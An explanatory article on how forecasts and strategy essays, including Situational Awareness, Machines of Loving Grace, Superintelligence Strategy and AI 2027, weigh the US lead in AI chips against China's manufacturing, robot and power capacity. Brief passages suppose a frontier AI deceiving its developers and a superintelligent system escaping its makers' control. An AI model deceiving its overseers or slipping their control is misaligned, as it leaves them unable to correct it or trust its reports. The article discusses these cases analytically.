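# How scenario forecasts model the US compute lead against China's industrial scale

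## What the US compute lead and China's industrial scale measure

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), but with different strengths. American companies own most of the world's AI chips. China produces more manufactured goods than any other country, and in 2025 it installed more factory robots than the rest of the world. Since 2024 several groups of researchers and forecasters have written about a race between the two countries to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. They disagree about which strength would decide the race.

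Chips and factories would matter at different stages of such a race. Chips help a country build better AI, and once a better model exists, its owner can copy it to any suitable computer within hours. Factories take months or years to turn designs into objects. A country with excellent AI and few factories might have designs for drones, medicines and robots that it could make only slowly, while its rival had the production lines but weaker designs. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the lead time, meaning how many months one country's best AI is ahead of the other's, and on how much factories can expand in that time. Several writers also ask whether either country could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

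### Scenario forecasts and strategy essays

A scenario forecast is a dated, detailed story about the future, with companies, governments, quantities and events in sequence. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is a well-known example. Forecasters who write such a story find it more plausible than rival stories of equal detail, but do not expect events to unfold exactly as written.

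A strategy essay argues for a policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), for example, uses forecasts to argue for what the US government should do about superintelligence. How far readers can rely on a number depends partly on whether it comes from a strategy essay or a scenario. Scenario writers have to estimate every quantity the plot needs, including those they are very unsure about, while essayists can leave out whatever their recommendation does not require and may favour figures that support it. Some documents are both scenarios and strategy essays.

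Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to check but less likely to come true. If a scenario needs ten independent steps and each has an 80% chance, the whole scenario has a chance of about 11%, though it may still be the most likely one of its length. A scenario that ends in an American victory therefore doesn't give the probability of an American victory, which is the total probability of every scenario with that ending, including the ones nobody wrote. Essays and scenarios also can't prove who would win, because there is no comparable race to test them against. If a scenario gives explicit numbers, however, readers can change one and consider whether the ending would still hold.

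### Compute and the intelligence explosion

In this literature, compute means the total processing power of chips suited to training or running advanced AI models. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers on data until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is called inference. Training, inference and researchers' experiments to find better training methods all use the same stock of chips.

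AI chips differ in speed, so analysts measure their processing power in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip launched in 2022. A hundred chips half as fast count as 50 H100e. The conversion ignores memory, the speed of the links between chips and software quality, so two clusters with the same H100e total can do different amounts of useful work.

Export controls are US and allied rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. The US government introduced the main set in October 2022 and has revised it several times. The chip limits reduce what Chinese companies can buy now, and the equipment limits reduce what Chinese chip factories can make later.

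The most important equipment is for lithography, the step that prints circuits on silicon with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines for advanced chips use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nanometres and can print much finer lines in a single pass. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, sells EUV machines, and export rules keep it from selling them to China. Chinese factories can partly make up for this by exposing the same layer several times with DUV, but each extra pass adds cost and spoils some of the chips. Making the most advanced chips economically requires EUV, so scenario writers have to guess when China will build its own EUV machines.

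An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress that results when AI systems do AI research and the better systems they produce do still more of it. Several scenarios date its start from the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineers, faster and more cheaply. Takeoff speed is the time from that kind of automation to superintelligence.

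Whether the cycle accelerates depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a country's stock of chips fixed, each round comes faster than the last if doubling the total research effort so far more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. Progress slows down if efficiency less than doubles. Compute limits both how many AI researchers can run at once and how many experiments they can try, which is the main reason to think that a lead in chips could turn into a larger lead in AI.

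### National totals and the best single project

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. But an intelligence explosion would happen inside a particular project, and rival companies divide the American total. Each company then splits its share between training, experiments and paying customers.

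A country with less compute can still have the larger AI research project if it concentrates that compute. In a hypothetical case, country A has 70 units of compute and country B has 10. The largest company in A holds 20 units and uses a quarter of them, or 5 units, for research towards its next model. The government of B gathers 8 of its country's units in one project and uses 6 for research, which is more than A's largest company uses. Consolidation means bringing the compute of several companies under one AI project, whether or not the state owns the result. Nationalization is the narrower case in which the state takes ownership or direct control.

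The American companies are so large that splitting US compute among them does not obviously cancel the lead. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. That is about 14% each on average, more than the estimated share that has gone to all of China. The comparison is rough because one estimate counts compute by owner and the other by country, and the five companies rent many of their chips to others. To have the biggest project, China would need to consolidate its compute heavily while American companies kept most of their chips busy with customers.

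### Factories and the industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is rapid growth of physical output that occurs when robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. Today a company that buys more machines soon runs short of people to operate, supply and repair them. Machines that could do those jobs would remove that limit. The robot economy, the part of production run by AI-directed machines without human labour, could then grow about as fast as its machines could build copies of themselves, until energy, raw materials, land or permits ran short. Some scenarios include special economic zones (SEZs), where a government waives ordinary permits and regulation so that companies can build factories and robots quickly.

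Doubling time, the time a quantity takes to double, is the usual measure of this growth. A stock that doubles every *T* years grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* years, so a doubling time of one year means roughly a thousandfold increase in ten years. A country with five times as many robots as another is 2.3 doublings ahead. If both countries double their stock every year, the country with fewer robots stays 2.3 years behind. If it doubles its stock every nine months while the other still takes a year, it catches up in about seven years. A large initial stock therefore matters a great deal over a few doublings, but over many doublings small differences in growth rates matter more.

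### Industrial scale in figures

Robot numbers usually come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body that compiles reports from robot suppliers and national robotics associations. Its *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025) gives the number of robots in American factories. *Executive summary World Robotics 2025 Industrial Robots* (Müller, 2025) gives the number in Chinese factories and both countries' installations in 2024. *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which the federation published in September 2026, gives installations in 2025.

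| Industrial robots | China | United States | China as a multiple of the US | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use, 2024 | 2,027,190 | 393,700 | 5.1 | Müller; International Federation of Robotics |
| Installed in 2024 | 295,045 | 34,164 | 8.6 | Müller |
| Installed in 2025 | 354,000 | almost 38,500 | 9.2 | International Federation of Robotics |

The ratio of Chinese to US robots is higher for new installations than for robots in use, so the gap between the two stocks is widening. Adding the 2025 installations to the 2024 stocks gives upper limits of about 2.4 million robots in China and 430,000 in the United States, because the sums don't subtract retired robots.

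These robot stocks are growing quickly by ordinary industrial standards, but slowly compared with an industrial explosion. China's stock grew by an average of 21% a year from 2019 to 2024, according to Müller, a rate that doubles it in about 3.6 years. The world stock grew by 9% in 2025, which would double it in about eight years. The International Federation of Robotics expects yearly installations worldwide to rise from 655,000 in 2026 to 806,000 in 2029, or about 7% a year. Human workers still build, install and maintain these machines, and the forecast assumes they will continue to.

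For a robot economy, the number of robots a country can make matters more than the number it buys. Chinese manufacturers supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China in 2025, or 55%, slightly below their 57% share in 2024. A decade ago China imported nearly three quarters of its robots, according to *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Foreign firms remain strong in the car industry, where automation is oldest and Chinese makers supply only 31% of the country's robots. The study also cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that the materials for a robotic arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United States.

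Robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing employees, reverses the ranking. The International Federation of Robotics' *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) puts the United States eighth in the world with 323 and China nineteenth with 193. Scheuter's *Foreword* (2025) to the federation's previous yearbook gave China a density of 567 for 2024, well above Germany's, while Grant-Chapman and colleagues give 166 for the same year. The two figures differ because they imply different numbers of manufacturing workers. With about 2 million robots in use, a density of 567 implies 36 million workers and a density of 166 implies 122 million. The newest figure, 193, uses employment data from China's national economic census. China has more robots than the United States because it has far more manufacturing, though a smaller part of that manufacturing uses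 them.

China leads on broader economic figures as well as on the robot count, though the size of the gap depends on the measure. In World Bank data for 2023, China accounted for a little under 30% of world manufacturing value added (the value of output minus the cost of bought-in materials and parts) and the United States for about 17%. This comparison uses market exchange rates, and Chinese factory prices are low, so it understates the difference in physical volume. The gap is wider in steel, where China made about a billion tonnes in 2024 and the United States about 80 million.

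Electricity supply is part of a country's industrial strength, and it also matters for compute because data centres need a lot of power. China's National Energy Administration reported about 430 gigawatts of new generating capacity in 2024. The US Energy Information Administration reported about 49 gigawatts of new large-scale capacity that year, including batteries but not rooftop solar. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor at full power. Most of the new capacity in both countries was solar or wind, which produces far less over a year than its rated maximum, so China's ninefold lead in new capacity does not mean nine times as many data centres. China's lead is smaller in electricity actually generated, where it produces somewhat more than twice the US total.

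### What today's robots can do

The International Federation of Robotics' count covers automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulators with three or more axes of motion, a definition it takes from the International Organization for Standardization. These are usually arms that weld, cut, lift or assemble. Warehouse vehicles and other professional service robots fall under a separate count, with almost 250,000 units shipped worldwide in 2025.

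Grant-Chapman and colleagues explain that industrial robots typically perform a very narrow range of tasks at high speed and precision, and that they pay off where the work is repetitive, the surroundings are predictable and production runs are long. Electronics and car making meet those conditions best, and together they took nearly half of the robots China installed in 2024. The Chang'An car factory in Chongqing uses more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles to help make a car every minute, but those machines could not move to a building site or build another factory. Two million such robots are therefore a poor substitute for two million workers. The robot count may also be too high, because subsidies give Chinese firms a reason to exaggerate their purchases.

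Humanoid robots come closer to the general labour that an industrial explosion would need, but companies sold only an estimated 16,000 in 2025, most of them Chinese. In many demonstrations a person steers the robot remotely, and Grant-Chapman and colleagues judge the leading Chinese firms to be, at best, years away from true autonomy. The hardware can often already handle the objects, but the software that would let it work alone lags behind. Chinese firms have an advantage in training data for that software because they have the most robots working in real settings. Training also takes compute, of which the United States has much more.

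## Strategy essays from June 2024 to March 2025

Four essays published between June 2024 and March 2025 were among the earliest long arguments about a US-China race to superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote the longest. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote two, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang wrote the fourth together. All five writers treat advanced AI as a main source of future military power. They differ on how much a shortage of chips would hold China back, and on what would happen if it didn't.

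### How China could catch up, according to Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner previously worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. By the time his 165-page essay came out, he had founded an investment firm focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Axios noted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). AGI means AI about as capable as people at nearly all cognitive work. He expects it around 2027 and superintelligence by the end of the decade.

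The China chapter of *Situational Awareness* predicts that American companies will develop much better algorithms than Chinese companies, then lose the advantage because they guard it badly. China could compete by making its own chips, building power plants and data centres faster than the United States, and stealing algorithms or finished models.

Aschenbrenner's argument about chips starts with SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which has reached the 7-nanometre process without EUV machines. He considers that process good enough because Nvidia's A100, the chip before the H100, was also made on a 7-nanometre process. The Ascend 910B, which SMIC makes for Huawei, performs about as well as an A100 and costs around $17,000. An H100 is roughly three times as fast and sells for $20,000 to $25,000, so a dollar spent on H100s buys 2 to 2.6 times as much computing. This is consistent with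 his statement that the Chinese chip is two to three times worse for the money.

This is a gap in price, and a country can have affordable chips without having many of them. Aschenbrenner calls the number of 7-nanometre chips China could make a critical open question, and sees only a "very reasonable chance" of large-scale production within a few years. He also notes that the Chinese chips still used Western high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, which the United States did not then restrict. The US government restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI's estimates of the two countries' shares of AI compute imply a sevenfold gap in quantity, much wider than the price gap he describes.

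Aschenbrenner also argues that higher chip production costs would add little to the cost of a data centre. Manufacturing, memory and packaging together come to less than 20% of what Nvidia charges for a chip, and chips make up 50-60% of the cost of a data centre. Tripling production costs would therefore raise the total by at most about 24%. He thinks China could bear even a tenfold increase without hugely raising data centre costs. His percentages only partly support this, because the total could roughly double if memory and packaging became ten times as expensive along with the processor.

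### Power for the largest clusters

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) extends a trend in which training compute grows about threefold a year. Aschenbrenner thinks electricity and construction, more than chips, will limit the largest training clusters, which are groups of chips connected to work on one model.

| Year | Largest training cluster, H100e | Cost | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | about $500 million | 10 megawatts |
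| 2024 | 100,000 | billions of dollars | 100 megawatts |
| 2026 | 1 million | tens of billions | 1 gigawatt |
| 2028 | 10 million | hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts |
| 2030 | 100 million | more than $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts |

He estimates that the 2030 cluster would use over 20% of US electricity production. The United States generates about 4,200 terawatt-hours a year, an average of roughly 480 gigawatts, so 100 gigawatts running continuously would take 21%. He also claims that China built about as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, which, if anything, understates the increase. Official Chinese figures show that capacity grew by nearly 1,700 gigawatts between the end of 2013 and the end of 2023, while the United States had about 1,200 gigawatts of large-scale capacity. However, much of the Chinese increase was wind and solar power.

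More electricity could make up for less efficient chips. Aschenbrenner suggests that Chinese chips might do half as much computation per watt, in which case a Chinese version of the 2030 cluster would need 200 gigawatts. Because China generates somewhat more than twice as much electricity as the United States, its cluster would use about the same share of the national supply as the American one. China would still have to make chips equivalent to 100 million H100s.

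He doesn't think the United States has to lose on power. The shale gas fields around Pennsylvania already produce enough gas for about 150 gigawatts of continuous generation. He calculates that 1,200 new wells could supply a 100-gigawatt cluster and that 40 rigs could drill them in less than a year. Using his figures for output per well and energy per cubic foot, however, the total comes to about 1,850 wells and 15 months of drilling. That's still quick, and he expects turbines and generators to be harder to get than gas. He blames permits, utility regulation and climate commitments for American delays, so in his account a change of policy could remove much of China's advantage in construction.

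### Stolen algorithms and stolen models

Better algorithms let a company train an equally capable model with less computing power. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves roughly threefold a year. He thinks that if American companies kept their discoveries secret, their lead within a few years could be equivalent to having a cluster 10 to 100 times larger, or two to four years of progress at his estimated rate.

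Aschenbrenner guesses that export controls raise the cost of compute for Chinese companies about threefold. He also forecasts that better algorithms could give American companies 10 to 100 times as much effective compute from the same hardware. With both advantages, an American company could have 30 to 300 times as much effective compute as a Chinese one for the same money. If China stole the algorithms, the ratio would fall to 3, and a government could make that up by spending three times as much. Aschenbrenner therefore cares more about security at AI companies than about tighter export controls. His forecast for algorithms relies on rival companies not finding the same improvements themselves.

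Aschenbrenner worries even more about the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If Chinese spies copied an AI system that could do AI research, China could start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind. He adds that it might go faster than the United States by taking less care. China would still need chips to run the model. With a tenth of the chips and equally efficient software, it could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers, though each would be as capable as an American one. Aschenbrenner doesn't calculate how much this smaller number would matter. *AI 2027* later took up that question, using specific dates for thefts and explicit compute shares.

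His evidence that companies are vulnerable includes a case in which US prosecutors accused a Google engineer of taking AI secrets to China. According to the indictment, the engineer pasted source code into a notes app, saved the notes as PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national programme, makes the stronger claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab. The Google case shows that an employee could take valuable secrets, but not that China has the algorithms or weights of the best models.

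### Why a two-year lead differs from a two-month lead

Aschenbrenner compares a lead in superintelligence to the American advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's military technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Superintelligent researchers might fit decades of weapons development into a few years, so a country one to three years ahead in AI could have a similar advantage. He thinks it might even be able to destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before they could be used, by finding submarines and mobile launchers and by shooting down missiles. These are his most speculative claims, because they require new weapons that work and factories that can make them in large numbers.

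He also writes that a lead of months could be decisive if an intelligence explosion were fast enough. Algorithmic progress of half an order of magnitude a year improves efficiency by about 20% in two months. He expects automated research to improve efficiency by five orders of magnitude in a year or less, which would make the two-month gain nearly sevenfold. But a country only two months ahead would be afraid to pause. If it found that its newest AI was deceiving its developers and stopped for six months to fix this, its rival would pass it.

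With a two-year lead, a country could pause to work on safety and still be ahead. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use part of its lead this way. Once an American victory looked certain, he would have it offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in return for limits on dangerous technology. He doubts that a treaty between two close rivals would last, because either could break it and reach superintelligence within months. The argument depends on a fast takeoff. If AI kept improving at today's pace, a two-month lead would have little military value, and a government would risk much less by giving it up.

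### The Project

In *IV. The Project*, the essay's next chapter, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will take charge of developing superintelligence, in a programme he calls The Project. This is mainly a forecast, but he also argues that no other arrangement would be safe. He thinks that a private company could not keep out Chinese spies and that a chief executive should not control a weapon comparable to a nuclear arsenal.

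He imagines the Project as a joint venture between AI companies, large cloud computing providers and the government, which need not involve nationalization. The relationship would resemble the one between the Defense Department and Boeing. Companies would agree to merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Combining the chips of the five largest American owners under government direction would give the Project about five times the compute of the average owner among them.

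Aschenbrenner expects officials to become alarmed in 2026 or 2027, after AI starts to automate software engineering and perhaps after a frightening demonstration or the discovery of Chinese spies. He forecasts that the Project will be under way between late 2026 and 2028, with an intelligence explosion by 2028 or 2029 and superintelligence by 2030. He would bring in Britain because Google DeepMind is based there, Japan and South Korea for their part in the chip supply chain, and other democratic allies, including NATO countries, for their wider industrial base. His proposal to include allies is one of the few places where he addresses the relative weakness of American manufacturing.

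The idea had reached Washington by November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-like programme for AGI. *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, published in The New Atlantis, treated Stargate, a data centre venture led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle, as a step towards The Project. Stargate involved spending on the scale Aschenbrenner had described, but private companies owned it and did not merge their research teams.

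Most of Aschenbrenner's political forecast had not come true by May 2026, according to Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. AI companies had not merged voluntarily, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, democracies had not formed a coordinated coalition, and export controls had become looser. Dubach calls this assessment provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2027-28 or later. Most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true or were on track.

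### Robots and factories after superintelligence

AI research happens on computers, so Aschenbrenner expects AI to automate it without waiting for robots. In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he describes robotics as mainly a machine learning problem, with the hardware close to solved. Automated researchers would find the algorithms robots need. Factories would then go from being run by people to having AI direct human workers, and finally to using swarms of robots.

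The result would be an industrial explosion, with the economy growing 30% a year or more, and quite possibly doubling several times a year. Aschenbrenner says that testing robots in the physical world and building the first ones by older methods might cause a few years of delay. Regulation could add to the delay, but he expects military competition to push governments to remove it. The chapter places most of this in the 2030s, after the race to superintelligence has been decided.

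Aschenbrenner thus assumes that the AI leader takes most of the gains from production, and he doesn't compare the two countries' starting stocks of factories. His growth rates range widely enough for that omission to matter. China has five times as many industrial robots as the United States, a gap of 2.3 doublings. If China's stock didn't grow, the United States would need about six years to close the gap at 30% growth a year, or about 14 months at two doublings a year. A two-year American lead would be long enough only at the faster rate. Current industrial robots are a rough stand-in for the general machines he has in mind, but the same calculation would apply to factories or machine tools.

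In a footnote about releasing models openly, he warns that free access to American superintelligence would let China build more than the United States, regulate less and "take over the world". So he expects China's industrial strength to decide the outcome if both countries have equally good AI.

### Objections to Aschenbrenner's account of China

Several critics say that China isn't racing to AGI. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (Transformer, 2026) points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's main national plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and aims to spread AI through the economy. China's latest five-year plan mentions exploring paths to general AI but doesn't commit to any of them. The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralize compute, which Transformer considers necessary for a serious state AGI project. The article also describes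 a wide range of views among Chinese scientists, some of whom think AGI will need a body that can interact with the physical world.

This evidence shows that Chinese policy isn't what American advocates of a race often say it is. It is weaker against Aschenbrenner's forecast, because he too thinks the Communist Party has not yet grasped the importance of AGI. He claims that dramatic progress, huge AI company valuations and trillion-dollar clusters will change that. This makes his forecast hard to test, since a government that has not started a project could always start one next year. A better test would be whether China begins to gather compute in one project as AI advances, which outsiders might be able to observe.

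Transformer also warns that talk of a race could start one. If American officials assume that China is racing, they may build a secret national project and refuse to negotiate, which would give Chinese officials good reason to respond. Aschenbrenner accepts that a close race would be very dangerous but thinks the United States can avoid one only by being far ahead. His critics think that trying to get far ahead would make such a race more likely. The dispute depends on how the Chinese government would react to American restraint, which neither side can observe unless the United States tries it.

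The same article discusses Aschenbrenner's financial interest. He set up a hedge fund shortly after the essay came out, and it now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion, invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. This interest is a reason to check his numbers carefully, but it is not evidence that they are wrong.

Others have argued that stolen algorithms would be of little use without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that engineers gain by doing the work. Aschenbrenner replies in a footnote that Chinese teams already have the engineering experience needed to train very large models, and that the recipe, such as a model's architecture and how to scale it, could be explained in an hour-long call. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 supports his claim about engineering experience.

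DeepSeek also casts some doubt on Aschenbrenner's expectation of a large algorithmic lead. Amodei estimated that DeepSeek's model was close to American models 7 to 10 months older. At Aschenbrenner's rate of progress, that delay amounts to a 2- to 2.6-fold difference in efficiency, well short of the 10- to 100-fold lead he expected. However, his forecast was for a few years ahead, and he said the gap would widen as companies stopped publishing their methods.

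Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024) argues that the assumptions behind AGI by 2027 need much more scrutiny. A later date would give SMIC more time to increase production and Chinese engineers more time to develop EUV machines, and the American stock of chips would be a smaller advantage if China's grew faster.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) is mostly about the benefits of powerful AI in medicine, science and poorer countries. A shorter section on international politics proposes an "entente" strategy, which Amodei credits to work at RAND, an American policy research institute. A coalition of democracies would protect its chip supply chain, quickly increase its AI computing, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority.

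The coalition would also share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Amodei hopes that as more countries joined, even the coalition's strongest opponents would find it better to accept the offer than to compete. Transformer describes the choice more bluntly, as one between converting to liberal democracy and confronting a superior AI-equipped military. Companies would still develop the AI, with no equivalent of The Project, and governments would run the export controls, the alliance and the armed forces.

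Amodei gives no figure for the compute gap and says even a temporary advantage might be enough. He is more cautious than Aschenbrenner about how fast intelligence turns into physical results, because experiments take time, machines have to be built, and laws and institutions slow people down. He expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, and doesn't expect superintelligence to transform the world in days. But he doesn't apply those limits to a contest between American and Chinese factories.

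Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, objected to Amodei's entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (October 2024). He argued that nobody knows how to control AI much smarter than people, so a coalition that won the race would lose control of the winning system. Whether this objection succeeds depends on how much safety work the coalition could do during its lead, and Amodei's proposal doesn't say how large that lead would need to be.

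### Chips and China's industrial base in Amodei's second essay

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, commentators were asking whether export controls had failed. Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argues that the controls matter more than before. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of the major American AI companies' stocks. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely happen in 2026-27. One million chips is twenty times DeepSeek's reported stock, so he was mostly concerned about a future gap.

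In one of the two worlds Amodei contrasts, China can't get millions of chips, and only the United States and its allies have the most powerful models, at least for a time. He calls this world unipolar. Because AI systems can help make better AI systems, he thinks a temporary lead might become a lasting one, but he says it's unclear whether it would.

If China does get the chips, Amodei expects a bipolar world in which both countries have AI that speeds up science and technology. He warns that they might not stay balanced. He thinks China could probably put more talent, capital and attention into military uses, even if its AI were only equal to America's. Together with its "large industrial base" and military-strategic advantages, this could help China take the lead in "everything". He mentions the industrial base only as one of several Chinese advantages, and doesn't measure it or discuss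 robots or how fast factories could expand.

Amodei, in discussing a bipolar world, and Aschenbrenner, in a footnote about open models, both think China could come out ahead if the two countries had equal AI, partly because of its industrial production. They disagree about how to prevent equality. Amodei says that only well-enforced export controls can keep China from getting millions of chips, while Aschenbrenner thinks China could make enough chips itself within a few years and sees stolen algorithms as the larger danger. This may be partly because Amodei is concerned with 2026-27, which leaves SMIC little time, while Aschenbrenner's largest clusters come in 2030.

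In *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong writer says the claim about a unipolar world is the part that seems wrong. The argument does have a gap, because fewer chips could delay China without stopping it. Amodei estimates that better algorithms make a given level of AI about four times cheaper each year. If a country has *g* times less compute than its rival, and nothing else changes, it needs log(*g*)/log(4) years of such progress to train the model its rival can train today. That is about 17 months for a sevenfold gap and two years for a sixteenfold gap.

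That estimate would be too long if China bought more chips or stole the model. An intelligence explosion would complicate the estimate, because the leading country's AI could improve greatly during the delay. Amodei's argument for export controls therefore depends on a fast enough takeoff, or on a military advantage that the United States can use within one or two years.

In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, he made a more modest claim about the importance of chips. He said three to five American companies had been able to make models at or near the frontier, and now one Chinese company, DeepSeek, could too. Whether DeepSeek stayed there, he said, would depend on how many chips it could get. He said he was still concerned about a race, particularly about the two countries being equally matched.

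404 Media, in *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important*, objected to the whole contrast. Its writer would reluctantly prefer American dominance through AI to Chinese dominance, but denied that these were the only options. Amodei's essay leaves out, for example, an agreement between the two countries and a world in which AI turns out less powerful than he expects. Anthropic returned to the question of American and Chinese leadership in a 2026 paper.

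### Superintelligence Strategy and the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organization. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. Less than two months before the paper came out, Wang had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war, according to Transformer. The paper argues against trying to win it with a government crash programme.

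The three authors think China would see such a programme as a threat to its survival and would try to stop it. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival approaching superintelligence could spy on the project, then secretly damage its training runs through cyberattacks. If that failed, it could attack the power supply or cooling of the data centres, and finally bomb the data centres themselves. Data centres are large and hard to hide or protect, so the authors expect sabotage to be easier than defence. Each country would hold back from a bid for dominance because it expected the other to attack.

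Aschenbrenner had noted the same incentive in a footnote, writing that countries would be tempted to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy gained a decisive physical advantage. He proposed protecting American data centres and building a lead so large that China would accept a deal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang instead want the threat of sabotage to remain credible on both sides, and suggest keeping data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

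For this deterrence to work, each government must be able to tell how close the other is to superintelligence and have time to act. It would work well in a slow takeoff in a few enormous data centres. A takeoff of a few months, driven by software improvements that spies could not see, might be over before a rival decided to attack. A government might also misread an ordinary training run and attack too early. Unlike nuclear deterrence, this approach relies on a threat to strike before the other side has done any harm, so a mistake could start a war.

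*Superintelligence Strategy* gives governments a large role, though they don't own the AI companies. They gather intelligence, prepare the means of sabotage, track advanced chips to keep them from smugglers and terrorists, and help companies protect model weights. The paper treats a country's stock of AI chips as a growing part of its national power, because chips will determine how many AI workers it can run. Its argument for deterrence doesn't depend on a particular ratio of American to Chinese compute, since even a country that was well behind could damage its rival's data centres.

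Physical production matters much earlier in this paper than in Aschenbrenner's essay. The United States gets its most advanced AI chips largely from Taiwan, which China claims and might blockade or invade. The paper therefore recommends building advanced chip factories in the United States, despite the higher cost. Aschenbrenner considered domestic chip factories less urgent than keeping data centres in the United States, and preferred to rely on factories in Japan and South Korea because construction there had gone better.

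Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want a supply of drones that doesn't depend on Chinese parts. China makes many of the world's small drones and their components, and could cut off exports in a war. An army with better AI but no drones to run it on would gain little. If deterrence holds, neither country uses superintelligence to gain control over the other, and they go on competing in chips, weapons and economic growth. The United States could lose that competition even with the best AI models if a war over Taiwan stopped its chip supply while China's factories kept working.

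## Compute, stolen models and state control in AI 2027

*AI 2027* depicts what Aschenbrenner feared, the theft of an American model. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. Kokotajlo had published a rougher scenario in 2021 that anticipated chip export controls and $100 million training runs. Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

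The group wrote the story one period at a time, from the months up to mid-2025 through to an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 readers. AI 2027 splits in October 2027 into a "race" ending, which the group found more plausible, and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. The group doesn't recommend either one. It chose 2027 as the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence, although its median forecasts were somewhat later.

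The leading American and Chinese companies in AI 2027 are the fictional OpenBrain and DeepCent. OpenBrain has a superhuman coder in March 2027, an AI better than any human at all AI research in August and superintelligence in December. Because this takeoff lasts nine months, a lead of even a few months could decide the outcome. The group thought the events of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster.

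### How the forecast counts chips

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, counts only chips at least about a quarter as efficient as an H100. He estimates that the world had 10 million H100 equivalents in March 2025 and would have 100 million by the end of 2027. The stock grows about 2.25-fold a year because each year chips become 1.35 times as efficient and factories make 1.65 times as much chip area. He expects high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to the processor, to limit production. Processor production itself is not a limit before 2028, since in 2023 AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them.

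Dean estimates China's share of the world's chips from who uses them as well as who owns them. Four Chinese companies (ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu) owned 9% of the world's stock at the end of 2024. Owners outside China and the United States had another 9%. Dean assigns half of that to Chinese users because much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese firms can rent chips or smuggle them home. This gives China about 14%, and he expects about 13% at the end of 2027. Only 2% or 3% of world compute went to Chinese development of general AI in 2024, and he expects 12% by the end of 2027. Since China's share of the world's chips hardly changes, nearly all of that increase comes from China moving chips to general AI development from other uses.

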